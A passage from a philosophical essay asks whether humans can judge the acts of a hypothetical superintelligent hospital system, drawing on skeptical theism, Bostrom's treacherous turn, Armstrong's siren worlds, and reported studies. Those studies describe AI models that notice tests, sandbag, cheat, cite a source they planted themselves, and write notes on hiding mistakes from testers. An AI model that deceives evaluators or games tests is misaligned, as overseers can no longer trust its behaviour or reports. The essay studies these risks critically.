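Doubt about morality itself is the least stable kind. If the minister no longer knew whether the patients' deaths mattered, she would have nothing to excuse, and the system would not need a reason. She also couldn't say that a hidden benefit would justify the deaths, since that is a moral judgement. Street makes the same point about theism, which can't survive a general doubt about moral claims because it includes the claim that God is morally perfect. The makers want the minister to distrust her judgement that abandoning the ward was wrong but accept that saving more lives elsewhere would make it right, though she reaches both judgements in the same way.

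## Whether good behaviour shows a good agent

The system ran the country's hospitals well for several years, and its makers cite this as proof that it is friendly. But if there may be unseen reasons for the deaths, the same is true of the cures. Perhaps the system produced good results so that it could stay in charge, for some purpose that nobody has guessed. Philosophers of religion discuss a similar problem about a wholly evil god.

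### The evil-god challenge

In *The evil-god challenge*, the philosopher Stephen Law (2010) asks theists why it is much more reasonable to believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good god than in one with the same power and knowledge who is wholly evil. Most people dismiss the evil god at once because the world seems to contain too much good for such a being to have made it. Law asks why the evil in the world isn't an equally good reason to dismiss the good god.

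We can reverse many theodicies to defend the evil god. Perhaps he gave us free will because cruelty is worse when someone freely chooses it, and he must tolerate some people choosing kindness. Perhaps he lets us love our children so that we will suffer more if they die. These sound like poor excuses, but theists have to explain why the original theodicies are better.

Law (2014) points out that skeptical theism is even easier to reverse. For all we know, every kindness in history was necessary for some greater evil that we can't imagine. Someone who accepts Bergmann's principles can't rule this out, because according to them the evils we know of may not be representative of all possible evils. She also can't use the good in the world as evidence for a good god, because she has no idea how likely a good god would be to produce it. Law grants that she might have other grounds for her belief,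 such as revelation, but we have seen that skeptical theists struggle to rely on that too.

*Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge* (2018) replies that the good in the world fails as an argument against an evil god, so Law has given no reason to think that belief in an evil god is unreasonable. This may answer the challenge as Law states it, but a theist who gives this answer still needs another reason to prefer the good god.

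### Are the two gods equally probable to begin with?

The main reply to Law is that an evil god is less probable than a good one before we look at the world at all. Page and Baker-Hytch give several arguments for this in *Meeting the evil god challenge*.

- To be good is to meet the standards for a thing of one's kind, as a good knife does by cutting well, and to be bad is to fall short of them. Badness therefore depends on a prior standard of goodness, and nothing wholly evil could be the ultimate source of everything.
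- Perhaps nobody can want something without seeing it as good. A being who knew everything would never mistake evil for good, and so would never want evil.
- If God's will or character determines what is good, then whatever a god wanted would be good, and no god could be evil.

Page and Baker-Hytch argue that if n is the probability that at least one of these theories is true, the probability of an evil god can be at most 1 − n. They don't claim that any of the theories is certain. This limit doesn't apply to the probability of a good god, because a good god is compatible with all of them.

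This gives the good god an advantage, but perhaps a small one. Suppose each god would have a probability of 10% if we ignored these theories, and that n is 0.6. If the theories don't affect the good god, he keeps his 10% and the evil god falls to 4%, which makes the good god two and a half times as probable. To make him a hundred times as probable in this way, we would need to be 99% sure that at least one of the theories is true, and few philosophers are that sure of any theory of goodness.

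The argument about God's will also proves less than it seems to. If it is right, we can't call a god evil for torturing everyone, but such a god is no less likely to exist.

Law has a reply to all of these arguments. Even if an evil god is impossible, we can ask how reasonable it would otherwise be to believe in him. If we would still reject him because of the good in the world, we should reject the good god because of the evil. Page and Baker-Hytch answer that this works only if the world doesn't contain far more good than evil, since otherwise the good would be stronger evidence against an evil god than the evil is against a good one. Law thinks estimates of how much good and evil there is are too subjective to carry much weight, but Page and Baker-Hytch point out that he relies on a similar intuition when he says that the world obviously contains too much good for an evil god to have created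 it.

They also consider what each god would probably create. A good god might create conscious beings to love them. A being consumed by hatred might hate even itself, and so perhaps create nothing. This argument is speculative, since we know very little about the psychology of evil gods. Skeptical theists in particular can't use it if they think God's conduct is unpredictable.

None of this helps the makers of the hospital system. Nobody thinks that the system is the ultimate source of everything or that its preferences determine what is good. The idea that nobody can knowingly want evil might apply to it, but only if its goals depend on its beliefs about what is good, and according to the orthogonality thesis they don't have to. Its good years could also mislead us even if it isn't evil, because they are consistent with an indifferent system too.

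### Danaher on the treacherous turn

Danaher's comparison between skeptical theists and people who fear superintelligence starts from an argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first superintelligence might become powerful enough to shape the whole future. The orthogonality thesis implies that its final goal could be almost anything. More resources would probably help it achieve that goal, whatever it was, so it might take resources that humans need to live. This could easily cause our extinction.

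Critics suggest testing such a system before releasing it. Its makers could keep it in a closed, simulated environment, usually called a box, and watch how it behaves in many realistic situations. If it is kind and cooperative in all of them, they could release it.

Bostrom replies that the system might be planning a treacherous turn and behaving well so that it is let out of the box. It might also do badly on some of its tests to hide how capable it is, and in either case its makers would see what they hoped to see.

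Danaher compares this exchange step by step with the one about evil. The theist believes that God exists, and Bostrom believes that a superintelligence could destroy us. Critics of the theist point to suffering that seems gratuitous, critics of Bostrom point to an AI that seems benevolent in every test, and both infer that things probably are as they seem. The theist and Bostrom both answer that God or the AI may have long-term plans that we are too limited to understand.

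Danaher admits three differences between God and a superintelligence. Only God is supposed to have created everything. The inference about God starts from apparent evil, while the one about a superintelligence starts from apparent benevolence. Finally, God has the greatest possible intelligence and power, while a superintelligence merely has far more than we do.

Danaher then draws two opposite conclusions. The first is that Bostrom's idea is absurd. If good behaviour can always be a pretence, then the AI systems we already have might be pretending too. In 2015, he suggested that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson might be hiding its intelligence until we trusted it with our roads or hospitals. Engineers routinely learn from repeated tests, and this has served them reasonably well. Danaher compares Bostrom to David Hume, who argued that we can't prove the sun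 will rise tomorrow from the fact that it has always risen before. Hume may have been right, but people still make plans on the assumption that it will rise.

The other conclusion is that the danger is even greater than Bostrom says. His scenarios may seem outlandish only because we are used to what humans can do, and we have no idea what a superintelligence would consider. If so, perhaps we should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already begun to deceive us. The benefits of AI would not be a good reason to continue, because we can tell that a medicine has helped us today, but we cannot tell whether the system that designed it will still be helping us in fifty years.

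Danaher refuses to choose between these conclusions. He thinks people on both sides first need to agree on how likely a scenario must be before we take it seriously.

Danaher later withdrew one of his examples in a summary of the paper for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, in response to an objection from the AI researcher Kaj Sotala. Sotala thought we could be confident that no existing system had reached this point because we knew a lot about how such systems worked. Danaher conceded that he had pushed the idea too far, but still doubted that we would know what to look for in a more advanced system. Sotala's objection shows that we can have evidence about an AI that doesn't come from its behaviour. Bostrom warns that a sufficiently clever system might defeat inspections of its internal workings too, but that takes more ability than behaving well in a test.

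### Ignorance and motive

Danaher is right that both replies block an inference from how things seem to how they are. But they block it for different reasons, and the difference affects whether Bostrom's reply is absurd.

Suppose a restaurant knows that a health inspector will come on Tuesday, and on Tuesday the kitchen is spotless. A customer might doubt that it will be equally clean on Friday, because a careless cook would probably have cleaned up for the inspection too. She can doubt this without doubting that we can learn from experience, or supposing that there are facts about hygiene that humans can't grasp.

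Bostrom's treacherous turn argument works in the same way, except that skeptical theists appeal to our ignorance of what a good God would do, while Bostrom predicts what an unfriendly AI would do. He argues that such an AI would have a motive to behave well, and good behaviour is the evidence we hoped would show that an AI is friendly.

Suppose that the makers of a new system think it equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and that a friendly system would pass their test with probability 0.99. If an unfriendly one would pass with probability 0.05, then by Bayes' rule a pass raises their confidence that the system is friendly from 50% to about 95%. If an unfriendly one would pretend to be friendly, and so pass with probability 0.95, a pass raises their confidence only to 51%. More tests of the same kind may not help much, since a system that can see through one can probably see through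 the others.

Because the treacherous turn depends on a motive, we can also say when to worry about it. The system must have goals that conflict with ours, realise that someone may be watching, be able to act differently when it matters, and expect to gain something by waiting. A pocket calculator meets none of these conditions, so we can keep trusting one that has always been right. Skeptical theists have no similar list, because they don't say what God's unseen reasons depend on.

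The treacherous turn also applies much better to an AI than to a god. An omnipotent being is never weak, so he never has to behave well while waiting to become stronger. If an evil god treats us kindly, he must have some other reason.

The treacherous turn also doesn't fit everything the hospital system did. A system pretending to be friendly would normally avoid abandoning a ward while the minister could still replace the system. If its good years were a pretence, it either made a mistake or thought it no longer had to pretend.

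### Plans that please the inspector

An agent that pretends to be good is dangerous partly because it knows what its inspectors are looking for. AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong shows in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that a similar danger can arise even when no agent is pretending.

He begins with an evil superintelligence that can only design possible future worlds and show them to us. If we approve of a world, it comes into existence. The AI can't lie about how to create a world, but it can choose which worlds to show. It therefore designs a siren world, which we would find irresistible on inspection but which contains terrible suffering where we wouldn't look. The AI can probably do this because a whole world is far too complicated for us to inspect fully.

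Armstrong then considers the problem without an AI. If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searched through every possible world for the most appealing one might find a siren world by accident. He also describes "marketing worlds", which need not hide any particular evil but are as good as possible at impressing an inspector. They may be terrible in other ways. For example, people in a marketing world might spend nearly all their time announcing that they are happy, which people in a truly happy world wouldn't do. A search for the most appealing world is therefore unlikely to find the best one.

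Suppose the minister has 1,000,000 possible plans for the hospitals, of which 10,000 are good and 990,000 are bad. Her inspectors like 5,000 of the good plans and only 990 of the bad ones.

A plan she picked at random from all of them would be good 1% of the time, but one picked at random from the 5,990 that please her inspectors would be good about 83% of the time (5,000 / 5,990). The inspection is therefore very useful, although the inspectors make mistakes.

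Now suppose that 100 of the 990 pleasing bad plans were built to please inspectors, and that they score higher than every other plan. A random pleasing plan is still good 83% of the time. But if the minister asks for the plan with the highest score, she will get a bad one every time. Her inspectors are no worse than before, but choosing the highest score selects their worst mistakes.

Armstrong suggests choosing at random among acceptable worlds, or searching fewer of them, though a small search may not find anything good. In the example, if the minister draws five of the pleasing plans at random and takes the one with the highest score, there is about an 8% chance that the five include a plan built to please. If she draws fifty, the chance is about 57%. A commenter proposed accepting the first satisfactory world found, and Armstrong thought this was better than his own way of limiting the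 search.

Another commenter objected that nobody can search through possible universes. Armstrong answered that we might still ask an AI to show us the consequences of its plan, and then approve or reject the plan. The hospital system could easily be in that position. If it proposes the plans itself, choosing among them at random won't protect the minister, because it may have designed all of them to please her.

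If developers train an AI, test it, and keep changing it until it passes, they may end up with a system that has good goals or one that is good at passing the test. Since 2015, researchers have found some evidence about which of the two developers are getting.

### What tests of AI systems have found

In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien uses the title term for an AI system's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, recalls in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, one earlier model commented that it might be in a test. His team saw much stronger signs of this awareness in o3, a later OpenAI model, and some of the training meant to improve o3's behaviour at least doubled those signs.

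That training was part of a study Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers trained models to reason about written rules against deception, then measured covert actions such as lying, withholding information and deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

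Part of this large improvement may have come from models behaving better because they suspected a test. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks and rarer when they added them. The researchers could not say how well the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. They also thought that these models were not yet capable of full-blown scheming, and the experiment does not show that the models had any long-term plan.

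In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of behavioural tests. OpenAI, which published the work, warned that future models might use such awareness to fake good behaviour during training. This prediction comes close to Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Models have also misled people about what they did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes six incidents from internal testing that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. One agent had correctly listed some large lakes but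 could not provide the source it needed, so it put its own answer on the internet and cited that. In other cases a model wrote notes on how to hide its mistakes from testers. OpenAI said it did not think the industry had solved these problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

The agent that cited itself gave the right answer about the lakes. Someone who checked only that the answer was correct and had a source would have been satisfied, though they would have learned nothing from the source. But cheating on a task is different from hiding a hostile goal for years, and a model may cheat only because its training rewarded good scores.

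The newest evidence is less one-sided. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar cases of real use, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. They should have done better there if they behaved well only when they thought they were being tested.

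The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the test and real cases only approximately and studied only six models. Still, the result suggests that a test can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better.

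### Is the treacherous turn absurd?

These findings answer much of Danaher's charge of absurdity. He compared Bostrom to Hume, but researchers have found that some AI systems notice tests and behave differently as a result, and there is no such evidence about the sun in Hume's example. It is therefore reasonable to give a passed test less weight when the system can recognise it as a test. The tests that have served engineers well were mostly of bridges, engines and simpler programs, which cannot detect that they are being tested.

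The charge still has some force against the stronger claim that no amount of good behaviour could count as evidence. Researchers discovered most of these problems by testing models, reading their reasoning and comparing their behaviour in different conditions, so the models had not hidden everything. We may have seen only the failures of models that were bad at hiding them, but that would also be true if no models were better at it. We would need evidence of how well present systems can conceal their failures before treating this as more than a possibility.

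Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes measuring this. If a model can often tell when it is being audited and can then hide its goals, we shouldn't expect an audit to reveal bad ones. If it is poor at both, a good result should count for more. This gives Danaher's question about standards a practical answer, which is to ask how likely a particular system is to succeed in pretending, not just whether a superintelligence could.

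Such measurements can be misleading because a system might do badly on purpose. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, another leading AI developer, thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and might deliberately underperform. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic but doesn't intend to rely on them alone. OpenAI similarly said in December 2026 that it combines fixed tests with monitoring of models in use and with other AI agents that search for bad behaviour, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

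It is hard to dismiss the point that good behaviour becomes worse evidence as a system gets better at recognising tests. More capable systems do seem to recognise tests more often, so we can't assume that the methods which reassured us about one system will work for its successor. This point is weaker than the conclusion Danaher draws from it, which would be premature on this evidence, at least in the form that we can learn nothing from how an AI behaves.

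The minister can use the hospital system's good years in the same way. If her inspectors always announced their visits, their reports tell her little. The survival rates on ordinary nights are better evidence, because the system had less reason to think anyone would check them. But a system that wanted to stay in charge would have looked after those patients too, since people notice when hospitals fail. She would learn more from a case in which the system could help patients only by giving up some of its own control, for example by telling her that the doctors in one region could do its job better.

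## Whether ordinary standards of reasonable conduct can rule an act out

The minister may never learn the hospital system's real aims. She could still ask, as an inquiry would about a doctor, whether it was reasonable to leave those patients untreated. We often judge people's conduct this way without knowing their motives. But we learned to do so with agents whose abilities are roughly like ours, and the system's makers may tell her that human standards don't apply to a better mind. Whether they are right depends on what "reasonable" means, which the courts and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon have both defined fairly precisely.

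### The reasonable person in law

In American law, people are negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. The standard is objective, so a bad driver can't excuse a crash by saying he did his best. Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, describes the standard as uniform across the population and says it rarely varies with a person's skills.

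Unusual skill can still affect what the standard requires. Dale Cavallino, a professional lorry driver, was sued after an accident, and the trial judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable lorry driver would have done. Cavallino challenged this in the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2015), arguing that everyone on the road has the same duty and that adjusting it to each driver's skill would make the law unworkable. The court disagreed. Under the "superior knowledge rule", someone with more knowledge, intelligence or judgement than most people must use it to notice risks to others. The court added that the same standard of reasonable care applies to everyone, and that an agent's skill is one of the circumstances that determine what care is reasonable.

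A superior agent has the same duty of care as anyone else, and other people's lives matter just as much, but the actions this duty requires may differ. An agent that knows more often has to do more, as when a doctor recognises a symptom that a passer-by would miss. Greater knowledge can also make more actions acceptable. A bomb-disposal expert may pick up a device that anyone else should leave alone, because she can tell that it is safe.

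This gives the minister a minimum standard. A reasonable doctor with those drugs in the cupboard would have treated the patients, and the system knew at least as much as a doctor. To justify doing less, it would need some further fact about the case, beyond being cleverer than a doctor. The minister can apply this minimum with some confidence but has little idea what the full standard would require. A court judging a lorry driver can ask other drivers what careful driving involves, but nobody can tell her how a careful superintelligence behaves. Negligence also concerns carelessness, and the system seems to have abandoned the ward on purpose.

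### Scanlon's test

Scanlon's test covers deliberate acts too. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposes that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that we test a principle allowing the act by asking how it would burden each person. If every alternative principle would burden someone else more heavily, your own burden gives you no reason to reject this one. We compare burdens one person at a time and don't add them up, so a thousand people's headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

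Suppose a principle lets hospitals abandon patients whenever they like. The patients could object that they would die under it. An alternative principle requiring hospitals that have the drugs to treat patients doesn't seem to burden anyone nearly as much, so the patients could reasonably reject the first principle. The result might change if treating them would have released a plague. Because Scanlon is asking about informed agreement, hidden facts can affect what people can reasonably reject.

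The agent's superiority doesn't affect anyone's right to object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Scanlon's view with the tradition, going back to Hobbes, that morality consists of cooperation that benefits every self-interested party. Morality of that kind would give us little protection from a superintelligence that could do everything better without us, since it would gain nothing from cooperating with us. Scanlon starts instead from the equal status that persons have because they can assess reasons, whether or not they are useful to anyone. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, explains that welfare matters on this view because a person could reasonably reject a form of argument that gave her welfare no weight.

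People can also reject a principle because of what it implies about them. Suppose a lawn will survive as long as 90% of people keep off it. If only a privileged racial group may walk on it, the others can object, even if they would prefer a rule under which nobody does. Similarly, we could object to a principle that exempts an agent from our rules just because it is superior. We accept that ambulances may pass red lights because they need to get patients to hospital, not because their drivers are better.

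If our status depends on being able to assess reasons, we don't lose it just because we can't assess the system's, though its makers might argue that we do. A patient who can't understand her oncologist's statistics can still weigh reasons, and still has a say in her treatment. But Suikkanen notes in *Contractualism* that critics think Scanlon's view has implausible consequences for animals and for humans with limited cognitive abilities. If they are right, a theory that protects us because we can reason may be missing something that matters about those who can't. We should want to know what that is before we meet an agent that sees our reasoning as very limited.

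Scanlon also thinks that whether an act is permissible doesn't depend directly on the agent's intention. In one of his examples, a dying patient wants the only drug that will relieve her great pain, although it will also kill her. Most people think the doctor may give it to her whether he wants to ease her pain or to hasten her death. If Scanlon is right, we don't have to know a superintelligence's intentions before judging what it did. Its intentions still help us predict what it will do next, so the minister needs to know about them before she trusts it again.

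### Rules that protect us from ourselves

Even if the duty to respect other people's lives applies to every agent, some of our particular rules may exist only because humans reason badly. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that human minds are "corrupted hardware". He thinks we evolved to believe sincerely that we should seize power for the good of the tribe, and then to use that power for ourselves. If so, a person's belief that seizing power would help everyone is poor evidence that it would. People therefore need to follow a rule against cheating their way into power even when they are convinced that breaking it would help everyone.

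Suppose a hundred people each become convinced that they must kill one innocent person to save five others, and only ten of them are right. If they all act, they kill a hundred people and save fifty. A strict rule against killing would be better, although the fifty people who could have been saved would die. If ninety were right, they would kill a hundred people and save 450. Judged only by the number of lives lost, the rule does more harm than good if more than twenty are right.

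Yudkowsky therefore doesn't think a society of AIs that estimated probabilities accurately would need the rule. He also imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate how much they harm others whenever they help themselves. Without a rule that they should help themselves anyway, they would suffocate for fear of using up other people's oxygen.

He considers the case in which someone can stop a train from killing five people only by pushing one person in front of it. He wouldn't push anyone himself, because he is human, and he would expect any decent superintelligence to find a better third option. But if there were only two options, and a Friendly AI judged it wiser to push the person even after considering how this would affect people who heard about it, he would not treat that judgement as an alarm signal.

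R. M. Hare had drawn a similar contrast in *Moral Conflicts* (1978). He imagines an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, the archangel sees at once what would follow from each possible action and works out what anyone in exactly that situation should do. At the other extreme is the "prole", who can't reason about moral principles at all and has to take simple ones from other people. Hare thinks each of us resembles both to some degree. *Moral Thinking* (1981) develops the idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* stresses that these are two roles a person moves between, not two classes of people.

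Ordinary people need simple principles because they are often short of time and tend to "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. For example, someone in trouble can easily persuade himself that a lie will do him a lot of good and nobody else much harm. The encyclopedia's article distinguishes the good done by acting on a principle from the good done by intending to act on it. Allowing adultery only when a marriage is already ending might do more good than a flat ban, if everyone applied the exception correctly. But some people would convince themselves that any marriage they wanted to interfere with was ending. An archangel would never deceive himself like this, so he could safely use principles with as many exceptions as he needed.

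Hare wants our principles to have some emotional force. He imagines smuggling a refugee out of East Germany and lying to the border guards. He would be sure that he ought to lie, but he thinks he would be a worse man if he didn't feel guilty. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that we can't sincerely see lying as wrong while also seeing that attitude as just a device for getting good results. Hare answered that a commander can think about tactics and the aim of the whole battle at once. But the objection should still worry anyone who gives an AI strict rules and also teaches it that rules are for minds that can't calculate consequences, because the AI will have a reason to drop the rules once it is confident that it can.

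An archangel's freedom from simple rules doesn't settle whether he may kill one person to save five. Hare notes that a follower of Kant could also imagine an archangel, one who applies Kant's basic moral principle directly to each case. That archangel might conclude that he must not use a person merely as a means. Hare's archangel is exempt from moral constraints only if Hare is right that correct moral reasoning leads to the same judgements as utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall.

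### What the victim can object to

Suppose a surgeon wants to kill a healthy man who has come in for a check-up, so that she can transplant his organs into five dying patients. He might worry that the transplants will fail, and she could answer that by showing him her perfect record. He would probably still refuse, because his main objection is that the organs and the life are his.

If a moral constraint rests on a claim of this kind, greater ability doesn't remove it, just as being an excellent locksmith doesn't entitle someone to enter your house. The man could waive the claim himself, perhaps by volunteering to die to save his own children, which suggests that the constraint comes from his claim and isn't only a precaution against the surgeon's mistakes.

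The same claim can also forbid an agent to let someone die. Scanlon gives the example of a hospital that has only enough of a drug to save either one patient or five others. Most people think it may give the drug to the five, but not that it may withhold an available drug from a patient so that surgeons can transplant his organs into five others after he dies. One explanation is that all six patients have a claim to the hospital's drugs, but nobody else has a claim to the man's organs. The hospital system had enough drugs for everyone, so if it let the patients in the ward die because their deaths were useful to others, it treated them more like the man with the organs than like patients who miss out when a drug is scarce.

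Hare would say that we resist such conclusions because our parents brought us up well. In Williams's example, a man can save nineteen innocent people by shooting a twentieth. Hare is glad that decent people would feel terrible about shooting him, but denies that this shows the shooting is wrong. He is right that a feeling we acquired for ordinary cases may mislead us in a bizarre one.

But his own argument has a gap. He reasons that if I say what ought to happen, I must accept the same judgement about an identical situation in which I am any of the other people involved. He concludes that I can accept only what is best, "all in all", for everyone. But I could also imagine myself in each person's place and then compare their objections one at a time, as Scanlon does. The meaning of the word "ought" does not seem to determine which method I should use.

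Scanlon's followers also face a difficulty, because each of the five patients will die if the surgeon spares the healthy man and so seems to have as strong an objection as he does. If none of the six knew which of them was healthy, each would have five chances in six of benefiting from a rule that allowed the operation. Scanlon doesn't ask people to forget who they are, but he still needs to explain why the healthy man's objection should win. Perhaps it should win because nobody could feel secure in their own body if others could take it whenever more people would benefit. This answer is plausible, but it depends partly on how often anyone would use the rule. Many people who accept it would still let the surgeon kill the man to save five million people, and then a hidden fact about how many lives were at stake could matter again.

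A superior agent may be exempt from some human rules and not others. Speed limits depend partly on human reaction times, and a rule against judging your brother's case guards against human bias. A machine with faster reactions and no such bias might need neither rule. The requirement to get consent for surgery is different, because it applies to surgeons however skilled they are.

### Who checks the archangel?

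Yudkowsky's exemption applies to an AI that really is well designed, but the minister has to decide whether to grant it to a particular system that someone has told her is well designed. A reader commenting on *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* pointed out that corrupted humans would program the AI, and that programmers hold contests to write code whose real purpose nobody can spot. Another reader replied that people are unlikely to deliberately give a machine a desire for power, but agreed that they might give it something similar by accident.

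Yudkowsky thinks a Friendly AI would not become corrupt by itself, because the human tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific biological adaptation. But corruption may not require such an adaptation. One commenter observed that a builder who does favours for his friends is a good friend, while a politician who does the same is corrupt. An AI might likewise cause harm by continuing to do something that was innocent when it had less power. Another commenter suggested that competition could make ruthless behaviour advantageous for any agent, whatever its history.

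The agent's own assurance that it is acting well doesn't help much. A drunk driver may feel able to drive, and Yudkowsky says that a corrupted mind sees its mistakes as plain facts about the world. Hare also warns that people who trust themselves to reason like archangels may turn out to be fallen archangels.

But our inability to check is not always a reason to keep the rule. Suppose the minister thinks a system is right either 90% or 10% of the time when it says that killing one person will save five. If she counts only lives, she should let it act as long as there is more than a one in eight chance that it is right 90% of the time. (At exactly one in eight, it would be right 20% of the time on average, which is the break-even point.) She would need to be much more confident that the system was reliable if the alternative were an unfriendly system rather than an unreliable one, because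 an unfriendly system could invent emergencies and might use its permission to kill anyone in its way.

A friendly system that understood her position would also have a reason to keep the rule, since people can't relax around an agent that may kill them whenever it calculates that it should. Keeping the rule could lead to more deaths in a real emergency. This reason is also weaker than the victim's claim would be, and it would largely disappear if the system could prove its reliability to everyone.

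### Passing every ordinary test

Ordinary standards can also approve an agent that they should not. Suppose the minister asks the system whether a hospital should save a child before a dog, how much it should spend on a new ward, and whether researchers may use mice to test a cancer drug. The system gives the answers that most thoughtful people would give. It says the hospital should save the child first because the child has a richer mental life and can understand and enjoy far more than the dog can.

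Many people would say the same. But there could be minds as far above ours as ours are above a dog's. They might be happier than us, make better art and never suffer from depression. A system that consistently applied its principle that richer minds matter more might decide to replace humanity with them. It could decide this without hating us or having lied to the minister, and it might even think that every year of delay was a terrible waste.

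Unlike a treacherous turn, this requires no deception, because the system could state its principle openly and apply it consistently. The minister's questions would not reveal the danger because, as long as no richer minds are available, the principle gives the same answers as a better principle would. A second system might save the child first because the hospital has a special responsibility to people, and it would agree with the first system about every patient in the country.

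She could ask both systems what they would do if they could create better minds than ours. Their answers might differ, although neither may have worked out all the consequences of its principles. She could also ask for their reasons, since "the child has a richer mind" and "the child is one of our patients" have different implications.

It is hard to find a principle that protects humans without protecting animals equally or letting something else outrank us. If all beings above a certain level of intelligence counted equally, a system might fill the world with minds just above that level, and we would have to decide whether two minds that merged counted once or twice. A constraint against killing helps more, because replacing us would usually mean killing people who have a claim not to be killed. But a system could keep the constraint and still give nearly all of the world's resources to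 our successors, harming us without intending to, much as engineers who flood a valley for a dam don't usually intend to kill the squirrels.

A more direct solution gives the system a specific commitment to the people who already exist, like a doctor's commitment to her patients. Too narrow a commitment could make it ignore suffering in animals or other minds that matter, but a commitment can leave room for wider concern, just as a doctor can put her patients first without being free to torture everyone else. Humans already cite their richer minds to justify how they treat animals, so a system that learned morality from us could easily pick up the idea, though nobody has shown how likely it is to extend its principles in this way.

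### Five acts

How firmly an ordinary verdict can stand depends on which hidden facts would overturn it, and on whether anyone could find them out.

| Act | Ordinary verdict | What would overturn it | Could humans check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty for its own sake | Wrong | Only a discovery that it was not really cruelty for its own sake | Often in part, by looking for a victim's suffering and for any purpose it served |
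| Killing everyone | Wrong | Everyone freely agreed, or faced something worse than death with no other escape | Agreement, yes; the threat, perhaps, but only beforehand |
| Killing one to save five | Disputed, but wrong if the victim's claim decides it | The victim agreed, or, for people who judge by results, there was no better way to save the five | Agreement, usually; the lack of a better way, rarely |
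| An unexplained restriction | Doubtful, and worse the more it costs people | A danger that the restriction prevented | Often, especially afterwards |
| An odd but harmless act | Acceptable | A hidden harm | Sometimes |

The verdict on cruelty is the firmest because cruelty means hurting someone for its own sake, which excludes excuses such as saving a life. Finding cruelty praised on Yudkowsky's stone tablet would not change that verdict. Telling whether a particular act is cruel is harder than condemning cruelty. A two-year-old might think a lumbar puncture was cruel, and we could make a similar mistake about a superior agent. On Scanlon's view, we should also separate the agent's motive from the act, because a malicious doctor can give a patient the treatment she needs.

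Killing everyone is harder to excuse than killing one person to save five, because no human would be left to benefit. The excuse would have to be that some other beings mattered enough to justify it, or that death was better for the victims themselves. The victims could reasonably reject the first excuse if they have the claims Scanlon thinks they have. The second is possible in principle, for example if everyone faced endless torture. But a superintelligence could usually tell people about the threat and ask what they wanted. If it killed them instead, nobody would be left to discover that it had been wrong. Even someone who accepts that there could be an excuse should therefore refuse to let an agent act on one that only it can see.

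People can agree on every fact about a case of killing one person to save five and still disagree about whether it is right. Many thoughtful humans say they would push the one person to save the five, so an AI saying the same is weak evidence about whether it is friendly. An AI that actually pushed someone would be more worrying, because its greater power should have made a third option easier to find.

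If the hospital system closed a corridor overnight without explanation and engineers found a gas leak the next morning, most people would withdraw their complaint. We can often wait for such a discovery when the restriction is short and people can undo its effects. A ban on leaving the country that separated families for years would need a justification much sooner, whether or not they had a right to an explanation.

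The system might also turn every bed to face north. Staff might find this unsettling, but an act doesn't wrong anyone just by being strange, and under Scanlon's test nobody has much to object to if turning the beds burdens no one. A nurse could still check that the patients can reach their alarm buttons. If they can, the fact that no human administrator would have moved the beds gives her no reason to turn them back.

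## Whether to defer to a better moral judge

Suppose the minister asks the hospital system whether it was right to leave the patients in the ward untreated. It says yes, and adds that it understands right and wrong far better than she does. If she accepts its answer only because she thinks it is the more reliable judge, without seeing for herself why the answer is right, this is called moral deference. She already defers to the system about medicine, and most of us do something similar when we believe that antibiotics kill bacteria, since hardly any of us could prove it. Yet many people who would take a stranger's word about antibiotics would hesitate to take anyone's word about whether a killing was justified.

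### What seems wrong with moral deference

The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath told Pierson and Gibert in the podcast episode *Sarah McGrath* that deferring to someone about morality differs from deferring about directions. Nobody is surprised if a driver turns left because his wife has a better sense of direction. But it seems strange if a man gives up meat and tells his friends that eating it seems fine to him but his wife says it is wrong, even if she is an excellent judge of moral questions.

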